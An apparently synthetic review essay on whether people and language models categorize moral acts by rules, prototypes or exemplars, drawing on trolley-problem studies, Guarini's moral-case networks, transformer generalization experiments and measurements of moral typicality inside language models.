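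In the same paper, Park argues that moral concepts sometimes contain small theories. These are either master principles that explain a person's other moral beliefs, or beliefs about how causes and intentions affect wrongness. Park reinterpreted existing experiments rather than running new ones. In a 2008 study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, people judged dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to save a group of villagers from soldiers. Some also had to press a button whenever the number five crossed the screen. This extra task slowed judgments in favour of saving more lives but not the opposite judgments. Park infers that people who favoured saving more lives did so by applying a utilitarian principle, which takes effort.

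Neeru Paharia and colleagues (2009) studied indirect responsibility. Participants read about a developer who owns contaminated land. In one version, the developer cleans up 40 per cent of it, builds homes and sells them. In another, the developer sells the land to a lesser-known company, which builds homes without any clean-up. Participants judged the developer less unethical in the second version, although the residents were worse off. The result held when participants were told explicitly that the second company was acting on the developer's behalf. Park takes this as evidence of a causal principle that people are more to blame for what they bring about directly.

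In a third study, Liane Young and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region that responds when people read about someone's intentions. Participants then judged failed attempts to harm somebody more leniently, which again suggests that people normally consider intentions when making moral judgments.

These experiments show that the number of lives, directness and intention affect moral judgment, but not that they do so because people apply a theory. A prototype of wrongdoing could include "did it himself" as a heavily weighted feature, and an exemplar model could give intention a large weight when it compares cases. Park's categories also differ from the usual ones. Park's sample prototype of right action includes "prevent harm" and "does not break laws", which most people would call rules. Park counts the greatest happiness principle as a theory, although it also works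 as a rule. Evidence for Park's theories is therefore partly evidence for rules. Park's later book, *The Psychological Basis of Moral Judgments*, concludes that moral concepts can have several kinds of constituents.

### Rules that people cannot state

The main rival to the prototype view also starts from the fact that people can't define their moral concepts. Speakers of English reject ungrammatical sentences without knowing the grammar they apply, and John Rawls suggested in 1971 that a sense of justice might be similar. John Mikhail turned this comparison into a research programme. *Universal moral grammar* (2007) sets out to describe moral knowledge with concepts and models like those linguists use for language.

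Its best-known evidence comes from the trolley problem. In the bystander version, somebody can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reported early results with these problems. Mikhail (2023) presents a comparison in which forty people gave verdicts, and most permitted the switch but not the push. The chi-square statistic was 29.0, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between the problem and the verdict.

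In Mikhail's explanation, the judge first works out from the story what the agent does, what the agent intends as a means, and what is only a foreseen side effect. The judge then checks for prohibited acts such as battery (unconsented bodily contact) and homicide. The principle of double effect makes an exception for some harmful acts when the harm is a side effect of achieving a greater good. Pushing the man is battery and is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

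Resemblance also predicts this result, since pushing a man to his death looks more like an ordinary murder than pulling a lever does. The same ambiguity affects Mikhail's criticism of Greene, whose brain-scanning study had attributed people's condemnation of "personal" harms to emotion. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail points out that 22 of Greene's 25 scenarios described what a lawyer would recognize as deliberate battery or homicide. People may have condemned these acts because the acts broke a rule. But battery and homicide are also typical examples of wrongdoing, so people who judge by resemblance to a prototype would condemn them too.

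Marc Hauser and colleagues, including Mikhail, ran a better test in an online study published in 2007, keeping two scenes alike except for whether the death was a means. In both scenes, the side track looped back towards the five people, so something on it had to stop the trolley. When the obstacle was a man, 56 per cent of participants permitted the switch. When it was a heavy object with a man standing in front of it, 72 per cent did. The same study found a much wider gap between the ordinary switch, which 85 per cent permitted, and the footbridge case, which 12 per cent permitted. Whether the death is a means therefore seems to matter, as Mikhail's rule requires, but something else must account for most of the footbridge effect. Park, following Greene and Jonathan Haidt, takes people's willingness to use the man on the loop as proof that they don't follow double effect consistently.

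Even if Mikhail's grammar predicted every verdict, that success wouldn't show that the mind contains the grammar's rules. Mikhail follows the vision scientist David Marr in separating what a system computes from the representations and algorithm it uses, and argues that a theory of what is computed should come first. A moral grammar is a theory of what people compute, and a trained network of the kind Churchland describes might carry out that computation.

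### Learning a rule from examples

Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition think that much of grammar is innate, because children hear too little speech to learn it all. Mikhail's comparison suggests the same about morality. But Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that ordinary learning could explain why people often think it worse to cause a bad outcome than to allow it, even though hardly anybody teaches children that distinction. Railton (2016) links the wider interest in moral learning to two decades of major changes in learning theory.

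Their explanation is statistical. Suppose a narrow rule forbids ten acts, and a broad rule forbids those ten acts and also ten ways of letting the same outcomes happen. A child hears about three violations, all of them acts. If the violations are a random sample, each had a one in ten chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a one in twenty chance under the broad one. Three such violations are therefore (1/10)³ / (1/20)³ = 8 times as probable under the narrow rule. After five examples the ratio is 32. The child never hears that letting the outcomes happen is permitted, but if it were forbidden, the child would expect to have heard of someone getting into trouble for it.

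In the experiments, adults learned an unfamiliar rule from examples of people breaking it. When every example was an act, participants tended to conclude that the rule did not cover allowing the same thing to happen. When the examples included allowing, they inferred the broader rule. People can therefore learn a distinction of this kind from a few cases. An exemplar model could give similar answers, because omissions resemble each other more than they resemble acts. Adding more examples of acts should distinguish the two accounts, because it should make a statistical learner more confident that omissions are allowed but would not make an omission any less similar to the cases stored in a plain exemplar model.

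### Experiments on moral categorization

A few psychologists study moral judgment as a kind of categorization. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray hold that people compare an act with a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim, and judge the act more immoral the more closely it matches. This is a prototype theory with one prototype for all of morality. Five experiments that Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward published in 2014 found that wrongs without an obvious victim still made people think of victims and suffering, as if filling in the missing part of the template.

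The theory is hard to test because it requires only perceived harm, and people may perceive harm in an act because they already condemn it. It also treats an act that matches the template more closely as both a more typical example of immorality and a worse thing to do. The theory can therefore explain why an email insulting the boss is less wrong than murder, but not what makes the email disrespectful.

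Landy and Bartels studied how people group different kinds of wrong. They borrowed a method from research on inference. When people are told that robins use a certain chemical in their brains, they think sparrows are more likely than geese to use it, because they class robins and sparrows together. In the moral version, 372 people read about one act and estimated the chance that the same person would commit another. For instance, they might estimate how likely someone who edges ahead in a line would be to drive past an injured man. The acts covered the six moral foundations, impoliteness and morally neutral behaviour such as parasailing.

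Moral Foundations Theory suggests one possible grouping, with care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. Participants instead treated violations of care, fairness, authority and loyalty as closely related to one another and to bad manners, and violations of liberty and sanctity as each less closely related to that group. The average estimate linking care and authority was 56 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for care and liberty. In a further experiment, 100 people read about one wrong and chose which of two others the same person was more likely to commit. Their choices matched the grouping from the estimates 74 per cent of the time.

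Some of this could reflect how common the acts are, since few people do the strange things that violate sanctity. Landy and Bartels therefore also asked for estimates with no information about the person and subtracted them. With the new grouping, learning of a wrong from the same group then raised the estimate by 13.3 percentage points, and learning of one from a different group raised it by 3.6. With the grouping based on Moral Foundations Theory, the figures were 11.6 and 5.3. Both groupings help predict the estimates, but the new one fits better.

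The results give the harm template little support. If harm were the centre of the moral domain, care violations might be the most closely related to all the others, but authority violations were slightly more closely related. This is a loose test, because participants judged what a person would do next, not how wrong an act was. For the same reason, the experiments provide little evidence about rules and prototypes. They measure how the categories relate to each other, whereas the three hypotheses concern how an act is classified. Landy and Bartels doubt that their large group has a definition and suggest that its members share a family resemblance, but they did not test this.

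Cillian McHugh and colleagues move further away from fixed categories in their 2022 account, Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC). They argue that people learn to sort things into right and wrong as a skill, while pursuing goals, and that repetition turns some of these classifications into habits. A verdict can be stable because the person has made it many times, and can change when the context or goal changes. MJAC is a theoretical proposal with suggestions for experiments. It does not settle whether people use prototypes or exemplars, but it gives a reason to expect that one person might judge the same act by different features on different occasions.

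### Particularism and the need for a pattern

The dispute about concepts overlaps with an older one in ethics. Moral particularists hold that no finite set of principles captures what matters morally, because a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may be irrelevant or count against it in another. In Jonathan Dancy's example, having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Zheng explains in *Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* how prototypes have entered the argument. If the categories in a moral rule have fuzzy edges, the rule alone can't settle every case, and people must look at the particular situation to decide how the category applies.

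Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that particularism makes moral language impossible to learn. Everyone learns the word "right" from a finite number of cases and then applies it to new ones, largely in agreement with others. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, a learner could not work out from the first cases how to classify new ones. The three philosophers concluded that there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

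The reply works against the claim that there is no pattern at all, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a set of principles. An exemplar model's verdicts also follow a pattern, but nobody could turn overall similarity into useful advice without listing the stored cases. Particularists can accept patterns of this sort, and generalists can point out that such patterns are still finite and learnable. Similarly, if a trained network, such as the small one that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on moral cases, succeeds with new cases, it has found some pattern, but a person may or may not be able to write that pattern down as a principle.

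### People as a standard for models

Human results give researchers specific effects to look for in a model. If a model uses moral concepts as people do, its verdicts should change when a death becomes a means rather than a side effect, or when someone's intentions change. Researchers could also give it Landy and Bartels's questions unchanged and compare its whole table of answers with people's. They would need new stories for the trolley problem, because the model's training data probably includes many discussions of the originals, and it could simply reproduce the usual verdicts.

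Even if a model agreed with people on all of these tests, that would not show which structure the model uses, because the structure people use is in dispute. People also don't share a single pattern for a model to match. When Landy and Bartels checked participants individually, 226 out of 366 leaned towards the new grouping, but the typical correlation with it was only 0.04, so their taxonomy describes the average much better than it describes most individual participants.

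People's judgments are also not always ones that a model's builders would want to copy. For example, some participants excused the developer for passing contaminated land to another company. A model that shared their leniency would be more human-like, but it might also approve a harmful plan more readily if somebody else carried out the last step.

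## How networks generalize from examples: controlled experiments

In 1999, Jonathan Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles, in answer to the charge that nobody could. Such a network adjusts its connections until its outputs match the labels on its training cases, without being given a rule. Experimenters can choose exactly which cases a small network learns from, which they can't do with a person or with a language model trained on much of the internet. Most experiments of this kind use shapes, word endings or household objects, but one of the earliest used cases of killing.

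### Guarini's moral case classifier

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, followed up Dancy's suggestion with a small network. According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, the network learned from 22 short cases. In one permissible case, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved; in an impermissible one, he kills her and makes a lot of money. The network did relatively well on 38 further cases, but it was sensitive to the choice of training cases. Unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in training, it could become biased for or against one sex. A rule about killing would apply whatever the killer's name, whereas classification by a prototype or a set of exemplars could depend on the name if it was more common in one category.

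Guarini concluded that a network might manage nontrivial classification without principles, but that reclassification was harder. People sometimes change a verdict after comparing two similar cases, as some of Stich's students did when they could not find a relevant difference between pigs and babies. Guarini's network could not do this. It also could not derive a principle from its cases or give a reason for a verdict, and Wallach reports that Guarini thought more advanced artificial moral agents would need to.

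In 2013, Guarini analysed a later version with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. This network read a case one phrase at a time. Each phrase was a short list of numbers representing Jack or Jill, killing or allowing to die, or one of 14 motives and consequences, such as revenge or the relief of extreme suffering. The numbers passed through 24 hidden units, and the network combined those units' values with the next phrase. A single output unit gave the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Training worked much better when the network also received a verdict on each part of a case as it arrived.

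Some of the cases came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini labelled cases of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and cases of killing for the same reason as impermissible. The network's classifications matched these labels for all the test cases of both kinds. Guarini then treated the 24 hidden values for each case as a point in space and measured how far one of the killing cases was from the average permissible case and the average impermissible case, allowing for how widely each group was spread. The killing case was closer to the permissible average, although the network classified it as impermissible.

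Predicting the verdict from the nearest prototype would have given the wrong answer. The output unit applies its own weights to the hidden values, so two cases can be close together in the hidden layer and still receive different verdicts. According to Guarini, each feature pushes the verdict in a constant direction but with varying strength. The network classified killing on its own as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless input, the network classified an act that brought freedom from an imposed burden as permissible. The two features therefore pull in opposite directions in the killing case, and Guarini suggests that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden layer but that the reverse is true at the output.

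Guarini calls such a feature a contributory standard and uses it to argue against the strongest forms of particularism, which hold that a combination of features counts only as an indivisible whole. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, had already questioned whether networks like these support Dancy's view. But a contributory standard isn't a strict rule, because no single feature determines the verdict. It is closer to a weighted sum, which a prototype model also computes. The networks show that a machine can learn a moral pattern from labelled cases, at least when the labels are consistent and the test cases recombine familiar phrases, but not which of the three structures it has learned.

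Programs that reason by analogy can also use either individual cases or summaries of them. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015) describes a program called MoralDM that compared each new moral problem with every stored case. This becomes impractical when there are many cases, so the paper explores comparing new problems with generalizations instead.

### One feature or all of them

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn from examples in two ways. Training on examples changes their weights, while in-context learning uses examples in the prompt without changing them. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked whether transformers generalize the same way from both.

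Chan and colleagues used items with two features, only one of which predicted the label. The items were lists of numbers, but a moral example is easier to follow. Suppose a learner sees lies to relatives and lies to colleagues, all labelled wrong, and truths told to colleagues, labelled permissible. It must then classify a truth told to a relative. The rule "lies are wrong" fits all the earlier cases and uses only one feature, so a rule learner answers "permissible". A learner that compares whole cases has no clear answer, because the new case matches the wrong acts in audience and the permissible ones in honesty. Chan and colleagues therefore treated consistent use of the predictive feature as a sign of a rule, and an even split between the two labels as a sign of exemplars.

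They did not consider prototypes, which make the same prediction here as the rule. If lying counts as 1 and honesty as 0, and a relative as 1 and a colleague as 0, the wrong cases are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which average (1, 0.5), and the permissible case is (0, 0). The new case, honesty toward a relative, is (0, 1). It is about 1.12 from the wrong average and exactly 1 from the permissible case, so a prototype learner also answers "permissible".

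An exemplar model can also give that answer if it gives most of its attention to honesty. With equal attention to both features, Nosofsky's generalized context model gives "permissible" a probability between a third and two-thirds, depending on how steeply similarity falls as cases differ and how often each case appears. The experiment therefore shows whether a network relies on the one useful feature or on all of them. This makes it a good test for an exemplar model with equal attention, but it can't distinguish a rule from a prototype.

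Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch. To test learning in the weights, they kept each item's label fixed throughout training and filled the prompt with uninformative examples. These networks always followed the predictive feature. To test learning from the prompt, the researchers gave other networks new random labels in every sequence, so the answer could be found only in the prompt. These networks split evenly between the two labels, and they were not guessing, because the prompt also contained a third label they could have chosen.

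The researchers then tested a 70-billion-parameter language model, using colour and shape words as features and nonsense words as labels. The model already tended to generalize by colour, so they compared its answers with a control condition in which neither feature predicted the label better than the other. When one feature was predictive, the model generalized by that feature more often than it did in the control, so it was partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model generalized almost purely by similarity to the examples.

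Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, which large models learn to expect. They trained a small transformer on sequences that required a rule, and it then applied rules to new prompts, which gives some support to this idea. Making the small networks larger had no such effect.

The study did not test how language models generalize from information stored in their weights, an important gap for moral concepts because a language model's concept of cruelty comes mostly from training. Such a test would have required control over the training data and large-scale retraining. The relevant evidence therefore comes from the small networks, which learned clean labels for artificial items. The language models in the study also date from 2022 and answered without writing out their reasoning. A current model could write "the label depends on the shape" before answering,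 and would then look rule-based whatever its activations were like.

### When a network memorizes and when it generalizes

More recent work suggests that transformers learn from a prompt in more than one way. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences of symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of sources, and each source had its own table of probabilities for which of ten symbols would come next, given the current one.

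With few sources, the network memorized each source's probabilities and used the prompt to identify which ones to apply. With many, it estimated the probabilities from the prompt itself, which also worked for sources it had never seen. With an intermediate number, it first generalized and then switched to memorizing after more training.

Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for generalizing and memorizing. The best generalizing circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt and combines the symbols that followed them. The best memorizing circuit builds a representation of the source from the whole sequence, and later layers use that representation to retrieve the right probabilities.

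The generalizing circuit works somewhat like an exemplar model, since it compares the current symbol with particular earlier ones and copies what followed them. Despite its name, the memorizing circuit is closer to a model with several prototypes, because it chooses among stored summaries, one for each source, rather than retrieving old sequences.

These findings do not overturn the results from 2022. Gibson and colleagues did not test rules against exemplars, and Chan and colleagues had found that adding classes did not make their small networks more rule-based. But the newer study shows that one architecture can learn quite different procedures, depending on how varied its data are and how long it trains. So a finding about one trained transformer may not apply to another, or even to the same one later in training.

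### Nouns from invented adjectives

Chan and colleagues' data had a feature that determined every label, but natural language is less regular. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines how English makes nouns from adjectives by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity*, as in "availability", and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary between the two.

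The researchers studied GPT-J, an open language model whose training text is public. They fitted two psychological models to the adjectives and nouns in that text. The rule model infers many rules, some broad and some narrow, and applies the most reliable one that matches a new word. The exemplar model is the generalized context model, with stored words as its exemplars. Each model had two versions, one that counted every distinct word once (types) and one that counted every occurrence (tokens).

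They then invented 50 adjectives with each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns appeared in the training text. For each adjective, they used 12 prompts to record which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability. The table shows how often each psychological model predicted the same noun as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
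|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All the models make the same predictions for the regular endings, so their fits are identical. The exemplar model that counts tokens fits best on the variable endings. The invented word "pepulative" shows why. Both versions of the rule model apply a rule that words in *-tive* take *-ity*. Most of the similar words in the training text take *-ity*, but some of the closest have very common nouns in *-ness*. For example, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. The exemplar model that counts tokens therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

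The token-counting exemplar model fits GPT-J reliably better than all three alternatives for *-ous*, but for *-ive* its lead over the token-counting rule model is not statistically significant. The type-counting exemplar model fits worst on both endings, so exemplars help only if frequent words weigh more. Even the best model disagrees with GPT-J on about three in ten of these words, although each has only two possible answers. Hofmann and colleagues did not fit a prototype model.

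They also argue that GPT-J doesn't use rules even for regular endings. When only one of the two possible nouns appears in the training text, GPT-J is more confident in it if it occurs more than 100 times than if it occurs ten times or fewer. This is true for every ending they tested. They reason that if a rule produced the regular nouns, the frequency of a particular noun should make no difference. But a model could have a rule and also memorize common words, which would increase its confidence in words the rule could produce anyway. The invented words provide a small piece of more direct evidence, because with one prompt GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", which a strict rule for *-ish* would never allow.

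People don't seem to count words in this way. When 22 English speakers chose between the nouns, the exemplar model that counts types best matched their majority choices, with 76 per cent agreement for *-ive* and 64 per cent for *-ous*. GPT-J matched 63 and 50 per cent. GPT-4, which is later and larger, matched 44 and 40 per cent, so scale had not made the choices more like people's.

The results seem to conflict with those of Chan and colleagues, since GPT-J also learned its word endings during training but looked more like an exemplar model. The difference probably lies in the data. In the artificial task, one feature predicted every label perfectly, so once a network had learned that feature, the others could not improve its predictions. No such feature exists for adjectives in *-ive*, where a word's particular neighbours carry extra information. A network trained on both kinds of data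 could plausibly look rule-like on one and similarity-based on the other.

### Sorting objects by the nearest average

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* did include prototypes. In that study, a prototype strategy and an exemplar strategy sorted everyday objects about equally well using a language model's representations of them. To obtain these representations, Ningyu Xu and colleagues gave a base model, LLaMA3-70B, descriptions such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and had it produce the matching word. The prompt also contained examples of the task, usually 24. They recorded the activation just before the model answered and used it as the model's representation of the object.

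They then sorted 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food. For the prototype method, they took each object in turn, averaged the representations of the other members of each category, and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. This was right 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The exemplar method used the object's nearest neighbours instead of category averages.

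Xu and colleagues note that language models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. The researchers also removed every object that belonged to more than one category. Excluding such overlaps from moral categories would remove much of their difficulty, since breaking a promise to a friend can be both dishonest and disloyal.

In another experiment, the researchers included the description they were about to ask about in the prompt, paired with a wrong word or a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As the researchers added correct examples about other objects, the model gradually switched to the right word. A learner that relied only on similarity to cases in the prompt would have kept repeating the mistake, because no other case could be closer than an identical one. The model must have used the correct examples to identify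 the task, then answered using what it had already learned about the object.

### Typicality for everyday categories

A model can sort objects into categories well and still judge poorly which members are typical. In 2021, Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Taylor Rayz tested whether language models gave higher probabilities to category statements about typical members. The probabilities only modestly matched people's typicality ratings.

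Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They combined three classic sets of human ratings from the 1970s, two of them by Eleanor Rosch, into a collection of 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tested models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They first had an algorithm group the items by each model's representations, without giving it the human categories. For every model, the groups matched the human categories better than chance. BERT-large, a small and fairly old model, often did as well as much larger ones.

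Shani and colleagues measured typicality by calculating how similar the representation of each item was to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird". The correlations with people's typicality ratings were generally modest, and no model consistently reproduced the human gradients. They conclude that language models capture broad categories but miss finer distinctions within them.

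That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The representations came from the models' input layer, which gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, so "bat" has one list for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. Also, the name of a category is not its average member. The word "bird" appears in different sentences from the word "robin", so a model could have an excellent prototype of birds that is not especially close to the word "bird". The low correlations therefore count against one simple measure of typicality but leave open whether later layers contain a gradient of typicality.

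There is some evidence that language models' activations contain fine gradations within categories. Xu and colleagues also gave LLaMA3-70B a relevant context and used activations from a late layer to rank members of a category along a feature, such as animals by speed. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was about 0.82. Speed is not typicality, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier study of typicality.

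Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score is better when a grouping makes few distinctions and keeps members close to their group's average. The algorithm that formed the models' groups minimizes that same distance, and the researchers scored the human categories using the same model representations. This gave the models' groups an advantage, so their better scores do not show that language models store concepts as averages.

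### Applying the results to moral concepts

Clear cases of a moral concept, like adjectives in *-ish*, don't help distinguish the three models. All three classify perjury the same way, as they did the obvious frauds in the earlier worked example. Researchers can learn more from acts that people label inconsistently, such as flattering a friend or exaggerating on a dating profile.

It is reasonable to hypothesize that frequency also affects moral concepts, though nobody has shown this with Hofmann and colleagues' method. If every occurrence of an example adds to its influence on a language model, a fraud that filled the newspapers for a year could affect the model's verdicts more than hundreds of different frauds that were each reported once. The model's representation of a typical fraud would then reflect news coverage more than how people actually cheat each other. A researcher could test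 for this by comparing verdicts on new cases that resemble a famous scandal with verdicts on equally serious cases that resemble an obscure one.

Other results do not carry over to moral concepts. The finding that transformers learn rules in their weights comes from items with one perfectly predictive feature, and no single feature predicts whether people will call an act cruel. The 91 per cent figure for objects is little evidence about moral categories, which overlap more. The weak typicality correlations for birds and furniture also do not predict how language models grade moral cases.

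Repeating the word-ending study with moral material would also be difficult. A program can count the nouns ending in *-ity* and *-ness* in the training text, but moral verdicts are often implicit. A novel may describe a betrayal over 300 pages without using the word. Someone would have to label the precedents, and the labels would depend on that person's own concept of betrayal. The study also used GPT-J, a base model, whereas most people use models whose post-training has changed their moral answers.

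Chan and colleagues' design is easier to adapt. A prompt could describe an invented community that condemns some acts and accepts others, with one morally neutral feature that predicts the verdict and another that does not. The model's verdict on a combination of features missing from the examples would show whether it uses the predictive feature or overall resemblance. If the acts were familiar ones, such as lying, the model might repeat what it had already learned about them. Fine-tuning the model on the same cases would test the more important question, though training on narrow examples can change much more in a model than the concept they illustrate.

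## Do models grade moral cases as people do?

Psychologists have had typicality ratings for birds, fruit and furniture since the 1970s, and researchers can compare a language model's ratings with them directly. Moral categories have no comparably established set of ratings. Researchers studying whether a model treats some acts as better examples of cruelty or betrayal than others have mostly used other ratings, usually of how wrong the acts are.

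### How a typicality test works

To build a typicality test, a researcher picks a category, collects cases that belong to it, and asks people how good an example each case is. The researcher then gets a matching score for each case from the model, either by asking it the same question or by recording its activations and measuring how close the case lies to the centre of the category. That centre might be the average of the members' activations or the activation for the category's name. Finally, the researcher compares the two orderings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

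Suppose people rank five lies from best to worst example: perjury, a false expense claim, a faked illness, praise for a friend's terrible cooking, and the surprise-party story. A model's order is faked illness, praise, perjury, expense claim, party story. The formula is

correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cases and d is the gap between a case's two ranks. Four of the lies have moved by two places, so Σd² is 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/120, or 0.2. The model agrees with people about the party story but considers insincere praise a better example of a lie than perjury.

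Most of the models that Shani and colleagues tested on everyday categories did worse than that. The researchers measured closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites. At the input layer, BERT's correlation with people's ratings was 0.38, and most text-generating models were below 0.15. Correlations were generally weaker still at the layer further inside each model that best separated the human categories. These comparisons still used the category's name as its centre. Even so, the low correlations for everyday categories mean that a weak gradient in a moral category would not by itself show that models have a special difficulty with morality.

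### What the moral labels record

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) provides the labels used in the main measurements of moral typicality inside models. Its 104,000 one-line situations come from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short stories. Paid workers wrote up to five "rules of thumb" about each situation, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Each of the 292,000 rules of thumb is a verdict on one kind of act, so it is not a rule in the sense of a condition that defines a concept such as rudeness.

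Workers then answered questions about the rules of thumb. They ticked which of five moral foundations applied, with care and harm combined as one option and liberty left out. They placed the judgment on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. They also estimated what share of people would agree with it, in bands from almost nobody to more than 90 per cent.

Forbes and colleagues did not ask workers how good an example of harm or betrayal an act is. Their judgment scale comes closest to measuring severity, but they told workers to transcribe the judgment in the sentence, even if the workers disagreed with it. A worker who thinks littering is unforgivable should still mark "it's rude to litter" as merely bad.

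The agreement scale records one worker's guess about how many others would agree, not actual agreement among the workers. These guesses depended partly on the worker's background, and women and people in cities, for example, tended to expect more agreement. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules of thumb, so researchers could measure actual disagreement on those. But most of the 292,000 rules of thumb have only one set of answers, out of 365,000 sets in total. The pool of workers was also fairly narrow, with 89 per cent identifying as white and 94 per cent having spent at least ten years in the United States.

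### Turning labels into vectors

A moral vector is a list of numbers that represents the moral content of an act. Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, used about 251,000 of them, which they built from the Social Chemistry labels on the basis of prototype theory. Their method may differ, but one simple way to build such a vector is to score the judgment from −2 to 2 and the expected agreement from 0 to 4, multiply the two scores, and enter the product under each moral foundation the worker ticked, with zero under the rest. The product runs from −8, for acts judged very bad with everyone expected to agree, to 8. Forbes and colleagues use this product in one of their plots, but admit that strict statisticians would object to treating ranked answers as numbers.

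The table applies the recipe to four acts with invented scores. The entries for fairness, authority and sanctity are all zero.

| Act | Judgment | Agreement | Care entry | Loyalty entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slashing someone's tyres | −2 | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| Saying something mean to a stranger | −1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Saying something mean to a friend | −1 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Buying groceries for a struggling neighbour | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

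Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the similarity between the slashed tyres and the mean remark to a stranger is 1, as if they were identical. The tyres' similarity to the remark to a friend is 0.71, because that remark also involves loyalty, and their similarity to the groceries is −1. Straight-line distance takes length into account. By that measure, the tyres are 4 from the remark to a stranger, 5.7 from the remark to a friend and 16 from the groceries.

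Which harms count as typical depends on the measure. Cosine similarity ranks harms that involve nothing except harm as the most typical, however trivial they are. Distance ranks harms of average severity as the most typical, so an atrocity is as atypical as a slight. Neither measure obviously matches what people mean by a textbook case of cruelty.

Multiplying the scores also mixes severity with agreement. If a sentence describes abortion as very bad and the worker expects half of people to agree, the score is −2 × 2, or −4. A rude remark that everyone mildly disapproves of also gets −4. A typicality scale should give these different scores, because the first is a borderline case and the second is a clear case of something minor.

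### The measurements on 23 models

If language models organized morality as people supposedly do, they would represent acts of care near one another and away from acts of harm, with the clearest cases nearest the centre of each group. Li, Teng and Wang looked for both patterns in the internal representations of 23 models. They report that the models failed to represent either the distinction between opposed moral categories or fine gradients of typicality within them. The problem persisted in larger models, across different architectures, and after explicit alignment training. They call it "moral indifference" and attribute it to models compressing distinct moral concepts into uniform probability distributions.

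Six months later, with Xia Hu as a fourth author, the group described the result a little more cautiously. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) write that models "often failed" to distinguish opposed categories or preserve typicality, and that the human categorization is "weakly preserved". The September paper again covers 23 models, finds the deficits at every model size and stage of alignment, and gives the number of annotations as 251,334. It also reports that conventional training on those annotations taught models the intended verdicts but left their internal categories largely unchanged.

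The failure to separate opposites is the more surprising of the two findings, because an ordinary chatbot can easily say that buying groceries for a neighbour is kind and slashing tyres is spiteful. Something in its computation must therefore distinguish them. The weak separation may mean only that the distinction takes up a small part of the measured space.

The sentences "She looked after her elderly father" and "She neglected her elderly father" share a topic, two people and most of their words. If a model's activation had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the moral quality of the act, the first sentence might be (10, 1) and the second (10, −1). Their cosine similarity would be (100 − 1) / 101, or 0.98, which is almost identical. Yet a later layer that used only the second number could tell them apart every time. The second number could also vary smoothly from slight neglect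 to abandonment, and the cosine similarity would barely change.

Studies that look for particular directions in a language model's activations, including *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), find distinct moral foundations inside models. Outside morality, *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) models people's graded judgments of whether events are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, using only each event's position along three such directions.

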